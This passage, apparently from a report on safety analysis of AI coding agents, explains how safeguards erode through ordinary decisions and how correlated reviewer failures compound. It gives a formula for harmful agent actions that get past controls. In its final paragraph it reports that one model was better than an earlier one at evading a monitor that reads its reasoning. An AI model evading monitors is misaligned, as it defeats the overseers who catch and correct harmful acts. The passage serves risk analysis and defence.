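The third method, FRAM, is used to find harm that builds up through ordinary work. A company grants exceptions to its permissions, removes alerts that rarely fire and gives the same reviewers more code to check. Each decision may be sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard. If three safeguards each miss 10% of bad changes independently, one bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each misses 20% independently, eight in 1,000 get through. If all three miss the same 20%, 200 in 1,000 get through.

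Reviewers can also lose their independence, because they read the agent's explanation along with its code and tend to check whether the two agree. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the share of activity the monitor covers, the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions.

These methods have serious limits. Different analysts could reasonably find different hazards in the same company. Carlucci and colleagues did not estimate probabilities or rank their findings, because they had no operational data, and they haven't shown that the patterns occur in practice. Analysts using FRAM also assume that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the method is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitor. Such an analysis would look much the same whether the company ran agent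 A or agent B, so it would help little in choosing between them.

The two approaches supply different parts of one estimate:

harmful acts that get through = tasks × share hazardous × agent's rate in hazardous situations × share the controls miss

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks, of which 10% are hazardous. The agent attempts a harmful act in 2% of the hazardous tasks, and the controls miss 5% of those attempts. One harmful act gets through, not counting any from ordinary tasks. If the controls deteriorate until they miss 20% of attempts, four harmful acts get through, but re-evaluating the model would show no change.

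The last term also depends on the agent, since some models are harder to monitor than others. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore measure how much its controls miss with the new version instead of reusing the old figure.
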